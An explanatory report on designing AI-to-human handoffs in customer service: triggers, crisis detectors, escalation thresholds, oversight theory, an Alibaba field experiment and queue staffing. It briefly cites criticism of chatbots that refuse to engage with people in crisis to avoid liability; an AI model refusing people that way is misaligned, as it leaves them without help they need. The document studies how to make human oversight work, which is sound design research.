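# Handing AI customer conversations to human staff as a safety measure

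## What a handoff is and what it needs in order to prevent harm

Many companies now let AI agents talk to their customers. An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that replies to written or spoken messages in ordinary language and can often act on a customer's account, for example by refunding an order, resetting a password or blocking a card. Most of the work is routine, but some of the people who get in touch are in danger. When a company has to explain what its AI agent will do for them, it often says the agent will pass the conversation to a human.

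A handoff is the transfer of a live conversation, and of responsibility for it, from an AI agent to a person. *Inadequate hand-off communication* (2017), an alert from The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, describes a handoff as "a transfer and acceptance of patient care responsibility achieved through effective communication" (quoted in a page of the same title by AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality). Under the alert, the sender must pass on the information and release the patient, and the receiver must take the information and accept the patient. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a set of rules for software in which people and AI agents share work, also requires acceptance at the end of a shift. One operator proposes a handoff, and the system reassigns the tasks only after another operator accepts it.

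The hospital comparison is limited because the Joint Commission assumes that the patient is already with the right receiver, and a company whose AI agent answers customers first can't assume the same about a customer.

The receiving person is the member of staff or outside responder who takes over. The trigger is whatever starts the handoff: a customer's request for a person, a fixed rule, an alarm from a detector, or a supervisor's decision to step in. The context record is what the receiving person sees about the case: the transcript, a summary, the reason for the transfer, and the steps already taken.

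### Four forms of handoff

In a live transfer, a person joins the same chat or call. A warm transfer introduces the customer to the next person and keeps the customer connected until that person has taken over. A cold transfer sends the customer to a queue, or gives them a number, with no introduction.

A callback is slower, because the company opens a ticket or promises that someone will ring or write. Responsibility passes to a staff member when they pick up the ticket, if it passes at all. In a referral, the AI agent directs the customer to an outside service, such as a crisis line or an ambulance dispatcher, so the person who takes over works for a different organisation with different records.

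The fourth form is review by staff whom the customer never meets. It is a borderline case, because the conversation stays with the AI agent and only a decision goes to a person. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* gives an example in which a customer with two active orders mentions cancelling one. The AI agent sends a staff member a question with fixed options and a default answer that applies if nobody responds in time. A wrong default about an order is a nuisance, but it could be dangerous if the customer has just described an overdose and staff are too busy to respond.

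A company's handoff figures depend on what it counts as a handoff. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into small checkable programs, includes a yes-or-no test for whether an agent's reply connects the user with a person. A live transfer passes, as do a ticket for a human specialist, a statement that a person will make contact, and a link that the agent describes as an immediate live chat. A phone number, an email address or a link to the general help page fails. An AI agent that answers a suicidal message with a hotline number therefore hasn't made a handoff, which seems right because nobody has accepted the conversation. However, the test covers only the reply, so a promised callback passes even if nobody calls.

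*SCOPE* then assesses whether the conversation warranted escalation and marks the agent correct when its decision matches that assessment. The agent can therefore be wrong by making a needless transfer or by missing an escalation, which means failing to transfer a conversation that should have gone to a person. Real cases don't always fit these two categories. The rubric in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) has a separate grade for replies that recognise the danger but respond too weakly, and a company that counts only transfers will miss those replies.

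### Service and safety

A handoff can serve two purposes. The service purpose is to solve a problem that the AI agent cannot. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of Alibaba's customer service, calls handoffs of this kind technical escalations. The safety purpose is to prevent injury, loss or abuse.

The two come apart in practice because of who asks for help. A customer with a billing problem knows that the AI agent has failed and will usually say so, or come back tomorrow. A customer in danger may not ask for anyone, and may not have until tomorrow. Each type of danger also needs its own response, which is why this report speaks of risk categories. There are four main ones, here with invented examples:

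- Suicide: a man cancelling his phone contract writes that he won't need it after the weekend.
- Domestic abuse: a woman wants her number off the family plan because her husband goes through the call list, and she asks the company not to send a letter to the house.
- Fraud in progress: a pensioner asks her bank's chat to raise her transfer limit while a caller from "the security team" waits on the other line.
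- Medical emergency: a customer wants a refund for a faulty inhaler and mentions that he can hardly breathe.

All four cases come in as ordinary service requests, and an AI agent could handle any of them well as such. In the second case, a routine confirmation letter could itself cause the harm.

Companies can also use handoffs to protect themselves rather than the customer. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) criticises chatbots that avoid liability by refusing to engage with people in crisis. (Several of its authors work or worked for Microsoft, which has an interest in chatbots doing more.) The child-safety experts interviewed for *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) mostly wanted chatbots to link young people to human support without trying to replace it, though several thought a chatbot was still better than nothing for a child who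 had nobody else. Neither source deals with customer service, but the difference between avoiding liability and connecting people with help matters there too. A refusal that includes a phone number protects the company even if nobody answers and the customer gets no help.

### The chain

For a handoff to prevent harm, four things have to happen, in this order:

1. Someone or something notices the danger.
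2. The customer reaches a person.
3. That person responds competently.
4. That person has the power to act.

The last three steps correspond to the receiving person's availability, competence and authority. The person is available if the customer can reach them in time and they can give the case enough attention. They are competent if they can recognise the danger and respond properly. They have authority if they can take the protective step without further permission, or get permission in time.

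A handoff fails if any of its steps fails. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (2026), by the consumer advocate Christopher Elliott, describes what happened after hackers emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account of $125. The company's automated assistant told her it couldn't process her request and offered to connect her with a human. She typed "Yes", and the assistant repeated the offer. This happened four times. The first step had more or less worked, because the assistant had established that it couldn't handle the case, but the second failed completely. PayPal returned the money after Elliott contacted the company. One of his readers did reach a member of staff about a wrong doctor's appointment, but she heard the same scripted phrase over and over and took the wrong date.

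Some arithmetic shows how much a chain like this can lose. The figures are illustrative and do not come from any company. Take 1,000 conversations with real danger in them, and suppose that the company notices the danger in 80%, that 70% of those customers reach a person, that 70% of those people respond competently, and that 60% of the competent ones have the power to act. Then

0.80 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.60 ≈ 0.235,

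or about 235 customers protected. No single rate looks scandalous, and three quarters of the customers still go without protection.

| | Noticed | Reached a person | Competent response | Power to act | Protected, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 70% | 70% | 60% | 235 |
| Better detection | 95% | 70% | 70% | 60% | 279 |
| More authority | 80% | 70% | 70% | 90% | 353 |

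Better detection saves 44 more people and more authority saves 118, even though detection loses 200 of the original 1,000 customers and the authority step loses only 157. Most of the 200 would have dropped out at a later step anyway, so perfect detection, with nothing else changed, would save only 59 more people, while perfect authority would save all 157. In a chain like this, the largest proportional gain comes from fixing the step with the lowest success rate, wherever it falls.

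Each rate applies only to the cases that passed the previous step. The 70% for competence is a share of the 560 customers who reached someone. A company that audits its staff and finds good responses in 70% of cases has learned nothing about the 440 customers who did not reach anyone.

A change in one rate can also move the others. Suppose the company raises detection to 95% by making its detector more sensitive. The detector will probably produce more false alarms too, which go into the same queue and increase concurrency (the number of conversations one worker handles at the same time). If the share of customers who reach a person then falls from 70% to below about 59%, the whole gain is lost. Better context can improve several rates at once. A receiving person who can see why the transfer happened is more likely to recognise the danger, and also has something to show a manager whose permission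 they need. If a better context record raised competence to 80% and the authority step to 70%, the total would rise from 235 to about 314 without any new staff.

The model leaves out time, so reaching a person after two hours counts the same as reaching one after two minutes. It also assumes that the protective step works once someone takes it.

### Why these conditions

The most useful theory here comes from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. The paper takes the main purpose of oversight to be mitigating risk, and argues that an overseer can do this reliably if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first three together are what a person needs to be morally responsible for an outcome.

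Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the risk, which in a handoff means authority. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work. Contact-centre examples would be a "flag for review" button that feeds a list nobody reads, or a bank worker who can tell a customer that a payment looks like a scam but can't hold it. Lacking authority may also affect how people see their own part. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with a choice, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

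They define epistemic access as sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation, including which action would avert the risk. The person receiving the handoff gets this knowledge from their training and the context record. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists minimum contents for such a record, including the original task word for word, the reason for the escalation with its evidence, and the AI agent's proposed next steps, labelled as a suggestion.

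Self-control depends largely on working conditions. The person must be able to decide on a course of action and follow through, which takes attention. Exhaustion undermines this ability, and so does a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Availability therefore requires self-control as well as presence. A worker at the desk with six chats open may still be unable to follow through on any of them.

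Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to everyone else's interests. In customer service, a role conflict is more likely than malice to undermine these intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must watch for unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. A worker whose bonus depends on short calls faces a similar conflict when a frightened customer needs forty minutes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but that a motivating job could make good intentions more likely.

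Competence is deliberately not one of the four conditions. On this account, a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, so competence contributes to those conditions. It is a separate step in the chain because a company can train for it and test it separately.

This theory doesn't fit handoffs perfectly. Sterz and colleagues discuss a person who supervises a system, and risks that come from that system. In a handoff, the person takes over from the system, and the danger often lies in the customer's life. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) partly close this gap in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They build on the same four conditions and list handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as the least demanding of three ways for oversight to work. They judge its success by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. But the four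 conditions still describe a person who is already on duty with the case in front of them. The theory therefore applies only after the first half of the chain has succeeded, when the danger has been noticed and the customer has reached a person.

### Green's objection

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that human safeguards of this sort work as well as people think. He surveyed 41 policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't provide the oversight that the policies require. They defer to wrong outputs and override right ones, even after training. Second, requiring a safeguard that doesn't work makes matters worse, because it reassures the public that a faulty system is safe and shifts blame from those who chose the system to the front-line worker closest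 to the error. In Green's example, Detroit police arrested a man after a false facial-recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The first flaw applies only partly to handoffs. Green's evidence concerns people who judge an algorithm's prediction and decide whether to follow it, whereas a person receiving a handoff takes over the case from the AI agent and can talk to the customer directly, though they may still defer to a summary that describes the case as low risk. The second flaw applies almost unchanged. "A human takes over in serious cases" sounds reassuring whether the handoff process protects 90% of customers or 20%, and if a customer comes to harm, the worker may be blamed because their name is on the transcript.

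The reply is that the conditions are specific enough to test. Sterz and colleagues say that critics who dismiss oversight before anyone has defined it are rejecting its good forms along with its bad ones. Green partly agrees. Before any agency adopts such an arrangement, he wants experiments, first with laypeople and then with the practitioners who will do the job, and he wants monitoring afterwards. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same demand in general terms, saying that a declaration that oversight exists proves nothing until someone checks correction rates, time spent, training and the handling of exceptions.

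Two recent papers show what such tests can look like. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) separates how well people think they checked an AI agent's programming work, what they visibly did to check it, and whether they fixed a planted defect. Only the last counts as effective oversight. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test the people and the AI together. They set a reliability target, choose the rule for sending cases to a human that meets the target with the least human review, freeze the rule and try it on fresh cases. On 750 audits of patient records, two AI systems that were almost equally accurate on their own (72.8% and 72.5%) needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same 76% target. An AI system's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much human review it will need.

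That was a retrospective audit, so nobody was waiting for a response, and a 76% target would be alarming if the customers were suicidal. Customer service is also harder to test. Chatrath and colleagues note that researchers can replay old cases under a new rule when a person only accepts or corrects finished work. A handoff changes what happens next, so researchers have to run or simulate it. Gaube and colleagues think that standard evaluation methods may not be enough for oversight in general.

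Green also argues that oversight that works can make it harder to object to a system that should not be in use at all. This argument holds even if the handoff is tested successfully. If an AI agent gives a despairing customer repetitive, unhelpful replies for twenty minutes before the transfer, reaching a well-trained person does not make those twenty minutes acceptable. The company would have to change the AI agent or keep it out of those conversations.

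## When the AI should transfer the conversation

A company has to decide in advance what will trigger a transfer. It can use customers' requests, fixed rules, detectors or supervisors, or let the AI agent escalate when it is unsure. Each trigger misses different customers, so a company that relies on only one will miss a predictable group of them.

### Requests from the customer

One trigger for a transfer is a customer asking for a person. The AI agent has to recognise a message like "can I talk to someone?" and start the transfer. This trigger produces few false alarms, because people who ask for a person usually want one.

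Transferring conversations only when customers ask for a human would miss many people in danger, because they won't ask. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani and Nguyen, 2025) draws on accounts from 53 people who had turned to conversational AI in a mental health crisis. Some couldn't get professional help, and some were afraid of burdening others. A person who chose a chatbot to avoid burdening others is unlikely to ask it for a human. People rarely contact a business such as a phone company for emotional support, but the same reluctance could easily keep a customer from asking for help.

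Fraud and domestic abuse can also keep customers from asking for a person. A pensioner with a fraudster on another line doesn't know she needs help, and a woman whose husband reads her messages may not dare to ask for it. The AI agent can partly address this by offering a person before the customer asks, but it then needs another way to determine when to make the offer.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule starts a handoff whenever a stated condition holds. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) puts such rules in a second program that monitors the AI agent. This program calls in a person when the agent keeps repeating the same action (more than three times, for instance), when the task looks too complex or consequential, or when a step takes too long. Xu's test is weak evidence for the handoffs themselves. The success rate rose from 75.8% of 512 runs to 83.6% of 517, a gain of 44 successes, but only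 three runs led to a handoff and only one of those succeeded.

Repetition and delay are signs that the AI agent is failing, but a rule for finding customers in danger has to be based on what the customer writes or wants to do. The usual method is to search messages for words on a list. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of this method on 102,471 messages that patients of a US telehealth company sent in October 2022. The search flagged 9,795 messages, of which 529, or about one in eighteen, were real crises. It missed messages with phrases such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist". The paper gives two conflicting figures for the number of crises missed, 28 and 4, which would be about 5% or less than 1% of all the crises.

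In customer service, a rule based on what the customer asks for may work better than one based on the words they use. A bank could require a staff member to handle every chat request for a sharply higher transfer limit. This rule would catch the pensioner's request even though her messages are calm and contain no alarming words. It would also delay honest customers who need a higher limit to buy a car.

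### Detectors

A detector is a program that scores messages or whole conversations for signs of danger and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers measure its performance by recall, the share of real cases it catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are real.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the British bank NatWest. An AI agent sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments, while a separate model looks for customers who want to end the chat or seem vulnerable and directs them elsewhere, such as to a specialist team's phone line. The bank's researchers report precision and recall above 90% for these handoffs, but they measured both on a set of trigger phrases, so the figures don't show how many alarms will be real on an ordinary day. The system also blocks messages that aren't in English.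 Unless the check for vulnerability runs before that block, it could miss a customer who switches to Polish in a panic.

Detectors also have trouble with indirect language. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Simulations*) audited Ash, a mental health chatbot, and found a user who had invented a code, with symbols for self-harm and colours for how close it was. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not flag the messages.

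### One real case in a thousand

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose that a company handles 1,000 chats an hour and that one of them involves real danger. The detector catches 90% of real cases and raises a false alarm on 1.1% of the rest. Per hour, that gives

real alarms: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

false alarms: 999 × 0.011 ≈ 11.0

The company makes about 12 transfers an hour, and about one in thirteen involves a real case (0.9 ÷ 11.9 ≈ 7.6%). The detector classifies 98.9% of chats correctly, which is less than the 99.9% it would score by never raising an alarm.

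Published scores tend to hide how many false alarms a detector would raise in real traffic, because researchers often test on collections with an unnaturally large share of real cases. *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* reports 98% precision for a crisis detector tested on 178 messages, of which 104 were crises. Two of the 74 harmless messages, or 2.7%, caused false alarms. If only one message in a thousand were a real crisis, that rate would produce about 27 false alarms and 0.8 real ones per thousand messages. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a study of suicide risk in online posts, acknowledges that its own data can't predict the number of alarms or their precision in real traffic. It proposes measuring precision at a fixed alert budget, meaning the share of real cases among as many alarms as the staff can handle.

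Two of the sources have data from real conversations, though both come from mental health services, where danger is presumably more common than in a shop's chats. Stamatis and her co-authors, some of whom work for the company that makes Ash, asked clinicians to read 600 randomly chosen conversations. The clinicians found a risk of suicide or self-harm in six. An AI judge had flagged eleven, including all six. Swaminathan and colleagues added a statistical model to screen what their word list flagged, which raised precision from under 6% to 66%. The model still caught 97% of the crises that reached it.

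| | Real cases in the test | Real cases caught | False alarms on the rest | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training an AI Chatbot* | 58% | 83% | 2.7% | 98% | 3% |
| Stamatis and colleagues | 1% | 6 of 6 | 0.8% | 55% | 11% |
| Swaminathan and colleagues | 0.5% | about 97% | about 0.3% | 66% | about 26% |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that each detector would make errors at the same rates in a different setting, which is optimistic. Still, the ranking reverses, and the detector with the best published precision would be the worst in use.

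The telehealth system does comparatively well because it works in two stages. The word list discards about 90% of messages, which raises the share of crises from 0.5% to 5.4% among the messages that reach the statistical model. A contact centre could copy this by having the AI agent ask a careful question after an alarm, before it transfers anyone. If that second check kept 95% of the real cases and removed 80% of the false ones, the 12 transfers an hour would fall to about three, and more than a quarter of them would be real. The check would also cause a short delay and a few more missed escalations.

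### Where to set the threshold

Loosening the threshold catches more real cases but causes more needless transfers, and the number of needless transfers for each extra person caught rises steadily. In a ten-hour day at the same company, with 10,000 chats and ten real cases, the middle setting catches nine people and causes 110 needless transfers. Suppose that a stricter threshold would catch seven with 20 needless transfers, and that a looser one would catch 9.8 on average with 500. (These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical.) Going from strict to middle adds 45 needless transfers for each extra person caught, while going from middle to loose adds nearly 490.

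The Ash audit compares a looser and a stricter threshold for flagging conversations, although it reviewed old conversations and the two samples come from different months. The researchers ran their AI judge four times on each conversation. They followed up September 2025 conversations that the judge had flagged at least once, and December conversations that it had flagged at least three times. After they removed the cases that the chatbot's own classifier had already caught, clinicians had 276 conversations to read from September and 68 from December, out of 10,000 each. The share with real risk was 16% in September and 51% in December. In three of the September conversations, a user at risk of self-harm had received no crisis resources, and the stricter threshold would have found all three. The looser threshold therefore gave clinicians more to read but found no more of these cases, though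 three cases are very few to go on.

A needless transfer can also harm the customer. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) includes an expert-written scale for rating chatbot replies to people who may be in crisis. When a message contains no crisis, the scale labels a reply "crisis inducing" if it wrongly assumes one and frightens the person. A customer who jokes that the returns policy is killing them and is sent a suicide-prevention script may also avoid the chat when they next need it.

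DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a formula for weighing these costs. Let *c*ₗ be the cost of bringing in a person, *c*ᵥ the cost of a wrong action by the AI, and *p* the probability that the AI is right. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*ᵥ, and escalating always costs *c*ₗ. The AI should therefore escalate whenever

*p* < 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*ᵥ.

By this rule, the AI should transfer the customer whenever the probability of real danger is above *c*ₗ/*c*ᵥ. If missing a real case is 100 times as bad as a needless transfer, the threshold is 1%. Swaminathan and colleagues used the same threshold in their system, which alerted staff to any message with an estimated crisis probability of at least 0.01.

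By this formula, the detector whose alarms are real one time in thirteen is worth having if a missed case is more than about 13 times as bad as a needless transfer, which hardly anyone would dispute for suicide. But the formula is only correct if escalating solves the problem. In the earlier illustrative chain, only 29% of the customers whose danger the company noticed ended up protected, which raises the threshold from 13 to about 45. The formula also requires every transfer to do the same amount of harm, which is no longer true once false alarms lengthen the queue.

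### The AI agent's own uncertainty

A company can also tell the AI agent to escalate when it isn't sure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how language models decide when to escalate, using recorded decisions from outside customer service, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled or a lender approved a loan. Each of eight models predicted the decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person. The researchers told the models how accurate a simple rule had been in similar cases and worked out the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

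That point was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same OpenAI family. A company that swapped one for the other to save money could multiply its handoffs without changing its instructions. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case.

When the researchers told a small Qwen model that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, its share of correct escalation decisions barely rose, from 62.0% to 63.9%. Letting it reason at length without that instruction had no effect (61.9%), but doing both raised the share to 78.8%. Training on worked examples raised it to nearly 100%, but every example stated how reliable the prediction was. Without that statement, which customer messages never include, the score fell to about 84%.

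Better calibration won't fix a more basic safety problem, which is that the model's uncertainty is about its answer and not about whether the customer is in danger. With the man who says he won't need his phone after the weekend, the AI agent can be entirely certain, and correct, about how to cancel his contract even though he may be at risk.

### How early language models recognise danger

The AI agent can also judge directly whether the customer is in danger. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 language models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side. The median model met 82.5% of the clinicians' criteria for recognising the crisis, but the weakest, Llama 4 Maverick, met 20.2%.

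In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still left out at least one step that the clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. Most of those conversations pointed the user to some human help, but 5.5% of them never did. The models also scored lower on conversations with several turns than on single messages (68.5% against 74.2%). The researchers tested general-purpose chatbots that had no staff to transfer anyone to, so these figures don't measure how often a contact centre would miss an escalation. They do suggest that when a model recognises danger, the surrounding software should start the handoff, so that the transfer doesn't depend on what the model writes next.

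Timing varies even more than recognition. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages over 30 days in late 2025, from an invented user who starts with mild odd experiences and gradually becomes psychotic. Claude Haiku 4.5 described the problem in clinical terms on day 3 and immediately told the user to stop talking to it and see a professional. Claude Opus 4.1 took until day 21 and then changed almost overnight. GPT-5.1 Instant recognised the problem on day 7 but never advised the user to step away from the chatbot. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, hadn't recognised it by day 30.

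The researchers call the day-3 response premature, but it is hard to tell from this test whether they are right. Every model saw the same user, who did become ill, so early alarms look good in hindsight. Counting false alarms would require a second script in which a tired and stressed person has odd experiences and then gets better. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested.

A slow build-up of warning signs matters in customer service, where the same person may get in touch six times in a month. A detector that scores each chat separately would rate all six as mildly strange and flag none of them for transfer.

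### Supervisors: the Alibaba experiment

Human supervisors can step into a conversation for reasons that no rule covers, but their attention is limited, so they miss what happens in the chats they aren't watching.

The best evidence on this trigger comes from a field experiment that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026. Alibaba ran it from 15 to 31 August 2024 on Taobao, its main shopping platform, and randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to the treatment group and 345 to the control group. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the experiment. In the treatment group, an AI agent handled the standardised chats that Alibaba considered suitable for it, under the worker's supervision, and the worker handled the rest alone. Control workers handled all their chats themselves. The suitable chats made up only 5.8% of the total.

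Two algorithms monitored the AI agent's chats. One detected frustration and other negative emotion in the customer's words, and the other detected requests that had moved beyond what the AI agent could do. When either detected a problem, the system transferred the chat to the supervisor, who could also take over at any time, even if neither algorithm had flagged the chat.

In chats suitable for AI, the treatment group finished about 15% faster, but customers rated the service 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Repeat contact, meaning the customer came back about the same issue within seven days, showed no clear change in the main analysis but rose 2.5 points in a finer-grained one. Random assignment makes these comparisons reliable.

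To study the handoffs, the researchers split the AI agent's chats by what had happened in them and matched each one to a similar chat that a control worker had handled from start to finish. The table gives the differences from those matched chats. (The paper reads its logarithmic estimates of duration directly as percentages, which understates large increases. The figures here are converted.)

| What happened | Share of the AI agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
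|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation, by algorithm | 44.1% | +21% | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Emotional escalation, by algorithm | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | no clear difference | −0.86 |

After a technical escalation, customers were served as well as if they had talked to a person from the start, but more slowly. After an emotional escalation, they were worse off on every measure. When supervisors stepped in on their own judgement, ratings were between those for the two kinds of escalation.

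Workers were assigned at random, but the type of escalation was not, which weakens the comparisons in the table. The matching used information from the start of the chat, including the topic, the worker's record, and the tone and urgency of the customer's first message. But an emotional escalation happens because the customer becomes frustrated later. Every chat in the emotional group therefore had a frustrated customer, while the matched group includes chats with and without one. Some of the 954 customers in the emotional group would have become annoyed with a human too, so part of the 0.93-point difference probably comes from annoyed customers giving lower ratings.

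Few customers left ratings. The emotional comparison uses 446 rated chats, including controls, and the supervisor comparison uses 418. The plausible ranges are about −1.3 to −0.6 for emotional escalations and −0.9 to −0.2 for supervisors, so it is uncertain which effect is larger. The difference in repeat contact is much more certain.

All of these outcomes measure the quality of service. Nobody recorded injuries or losses, and repeat contact would be a misleading measure of safety, because a customer who has come to serious harm may never contact the company again and would count as a resolved case. Frustration is also different from danger, so an algorithm that relies on angry words will miss the polite man with the phone contract.

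### Do late transfers make workers try less?

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of emotional escalations to timing. These transfers came late in the chat, after frustration had built up, whereas technical escalations and supervisors' interventions came much earlier. They argue that workers who take over a conversation that has already gone badly see little hope of rescuing it and put in less effort. If they are right, timing matters a great deal for safety, because a late transfer would make the human response worse as well as delaying it.

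The most striking figure in support is the worker's share of the conversation, which was 43% of all rounds (exchanges of messages) after emotional escalations and 65% after technical ones. But a late transfer lowers that share even if the worker contributes just as much. Workers contributed 5.1 rounds on average after an emotional escalation and 5.5 after a technical one, a difference within the margin of error. Judging by the averages, the AI agent contributed nearly seven rounds in emotional cases and about three in technical ones. A worker who contributed 5.5 rounds after seven from the AI agent would still have a share of only about 44%.

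Response times don't settle it either. Workers took 21.0 seconds to answer after emotional escalations and 20.0 after technical ones, and the intervals overlap.

Some of the evidence is sound. Workers sent 8.9 messages after emotional escalations and 10.0 after technical ones, and the intervals don't overlap. A language model also scored the workers' messages, and human annotators agreed well with its scores on a sample. It rated messages after emotional escalations lower for seeking information and offering solutions, but about the same for empathy. It classed workers as proactive in 44% of emotional escalations and 58% of technical ones.

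So workers probably did put in a little less effort, but lost hope is only one possible reason. After seven rounds with the AI agent, there may be fewer questions left to ask. Some customers are frustrated because the answer is no, which leaves the worker with no solution to offer. Payments were also the topic of 58% of the emotional escalations, compared with 41% of the technical ones, and the researchers didn't adjust the effort figures for this. The pay system may also have contributed. Workers earned by volume for chats suitable for AI, while a quality bonus multiplied their pay for other chats, so spending a long time helping an angry customer in a chat suitable for AI earned them little.

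The chats that supervisors took over also count against the explanation. They were transferred early and involved about as much effort as the technical escalations, but their ratings fell by half a point while ratings for the technical escalations didn't fall, so something besides timing and effort must affect ratings. Alibaba could test the effect of timing by giving a random half of chats a more sensitive emotion alarm and comparing the results. Until someone does, the case for early transfer in emotional conversations is plausible but unproven. In the main risk categories, the case for early transfer hardly depends on the theory about effort, because someone who is about to send money to a fraudster or has taken an overdose needs help quickly.

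### Separate supervisors or mixed roles

Workers in the treatment group supervised the AI agent while handling other customers themselves. Wang and colleagues found that this made chats that only humans handled about 2% faster and raised their ratings by 0.09 points, apparently because workers switched from them to other chats less often.

But a worker absorbed in one conversation can't watch another, and workers in the experiment had about three chats open at once. The researchers suggest that dedicated supervisors might notice a deteriorating conversation sooner and be more willing to step in, but that they could lose touch with ordinary customer problems and wear themselves out by constantly dealing with angry people. They don't think either arrangement is better in every respect.

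This comparison is partly conjecture, because nobody in the experiment worked as a dedicated supervisor. The argument for dedicated supervisors looks stronger for safety than for service, since missing one overdose matters far more than saving a few seconds on routine chats. Alibaba could have measured the difference by assigning a third group of workers only to supervision, but it gave the AI agent to all its workers the day after the experiment ended.

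## Availability: reaching a person who has time to act

Hackers emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account. She accepted the AI assistant's offer of a human four times but never reached one. She spent two weeks trying to get her $125 back, and PayPal's executive office didn't answer her letter. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* doesn't explain why the transfer failed. The assistant, which was still in beta testing, may have had no working link to the staff queue, or the queue may have had no staff, and Pollick had no way to tell which.

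A company can find a broken link by testing its own chat. Availability also depends on whether anyone is on duty, how long the customer waits, and how much attention staff can spare once they answer, and these take more planning.

An AI agent can answer at three in the morning, when many support teams have gone home. Even in office hours, one of the column's readers spends five to ten minutes on automated prompts and then gets voicemail nine times out of ten. Another complains about staff whose shifts end before they finish helping him, so he has to start again with someone else.

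Price can also keep people from reaching a human. Frontier Airlines charges up to $25 per passenger, each way, for help from an agent at the airport. According to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*, the chief executive of Klarna, a Swedish payments company, wants customers to choose between basic AI support and a premium service with human staff. Few people buy premium support in case they are ever in danger, so a company that charges for access to humans would have to waive the charge for safety handoffs.

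### How long the queue takes

The detector in the earlier example produces about 12 transfers an hour, roughly one of which involves real danger. If each transfer takes a staff member 20 minutes, that makes 240 minutes of work per hour, enough to keep four people busy without a break. Queueing theorists call this an offered load of 4.

Five people might look like plenty. But customers don't arrive at even intervals, and when several come close together, some of them have to wait. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out how long for telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century, and call centres still use his formula, Erlang C. Let λ be the number of transfers per hour (12), μ the number that one worker can finish per hour (3), *n* the number of staff, and *a* = λ/μ the offered load (4). Then calculate

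*S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)!

*T* = (*a*ⁿ/*n*!) × *n*/(*n* − *a*)

*S* represents the situations in which at least one worker is free and *T* those in which everyone is busy, each in proportion to how often it occurs. The chance that a customer has to wait is therefore

*P* = *T*/(*S* + *T*),

and the average wait, counting people who don't wait at all as zero, is

*W* = *P*/(*n*μ − λ).

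The team's spare capacity, *n*μ − λ, is how many more conversations it could finish in an hour than arrive. With five staff, *S* is 34.3 and *T* is 42.7, so *P* = 42.7/77.0 ≈ 0.55. The spare capacity is 15 − 12 = 3 conversations an hour, so the average wait is 0.55/3 of an hour, or about 11 minutes. The chance of waiting longer than *t* hours is *P* × e^(−(*n*μ − λ)*t*), which is 26% for 15 minutes.

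| Staff | Time spent busy | Average wait | Wait over 1 minute | Over 5 minutes | Over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 11 minutes | 53% | 43% | 26% |
| 6 | 67% | 3 minutes | 26% | 17% | 6% |
| 8 | 50% | 18 seconds | 5% | 2% | 0.3% |

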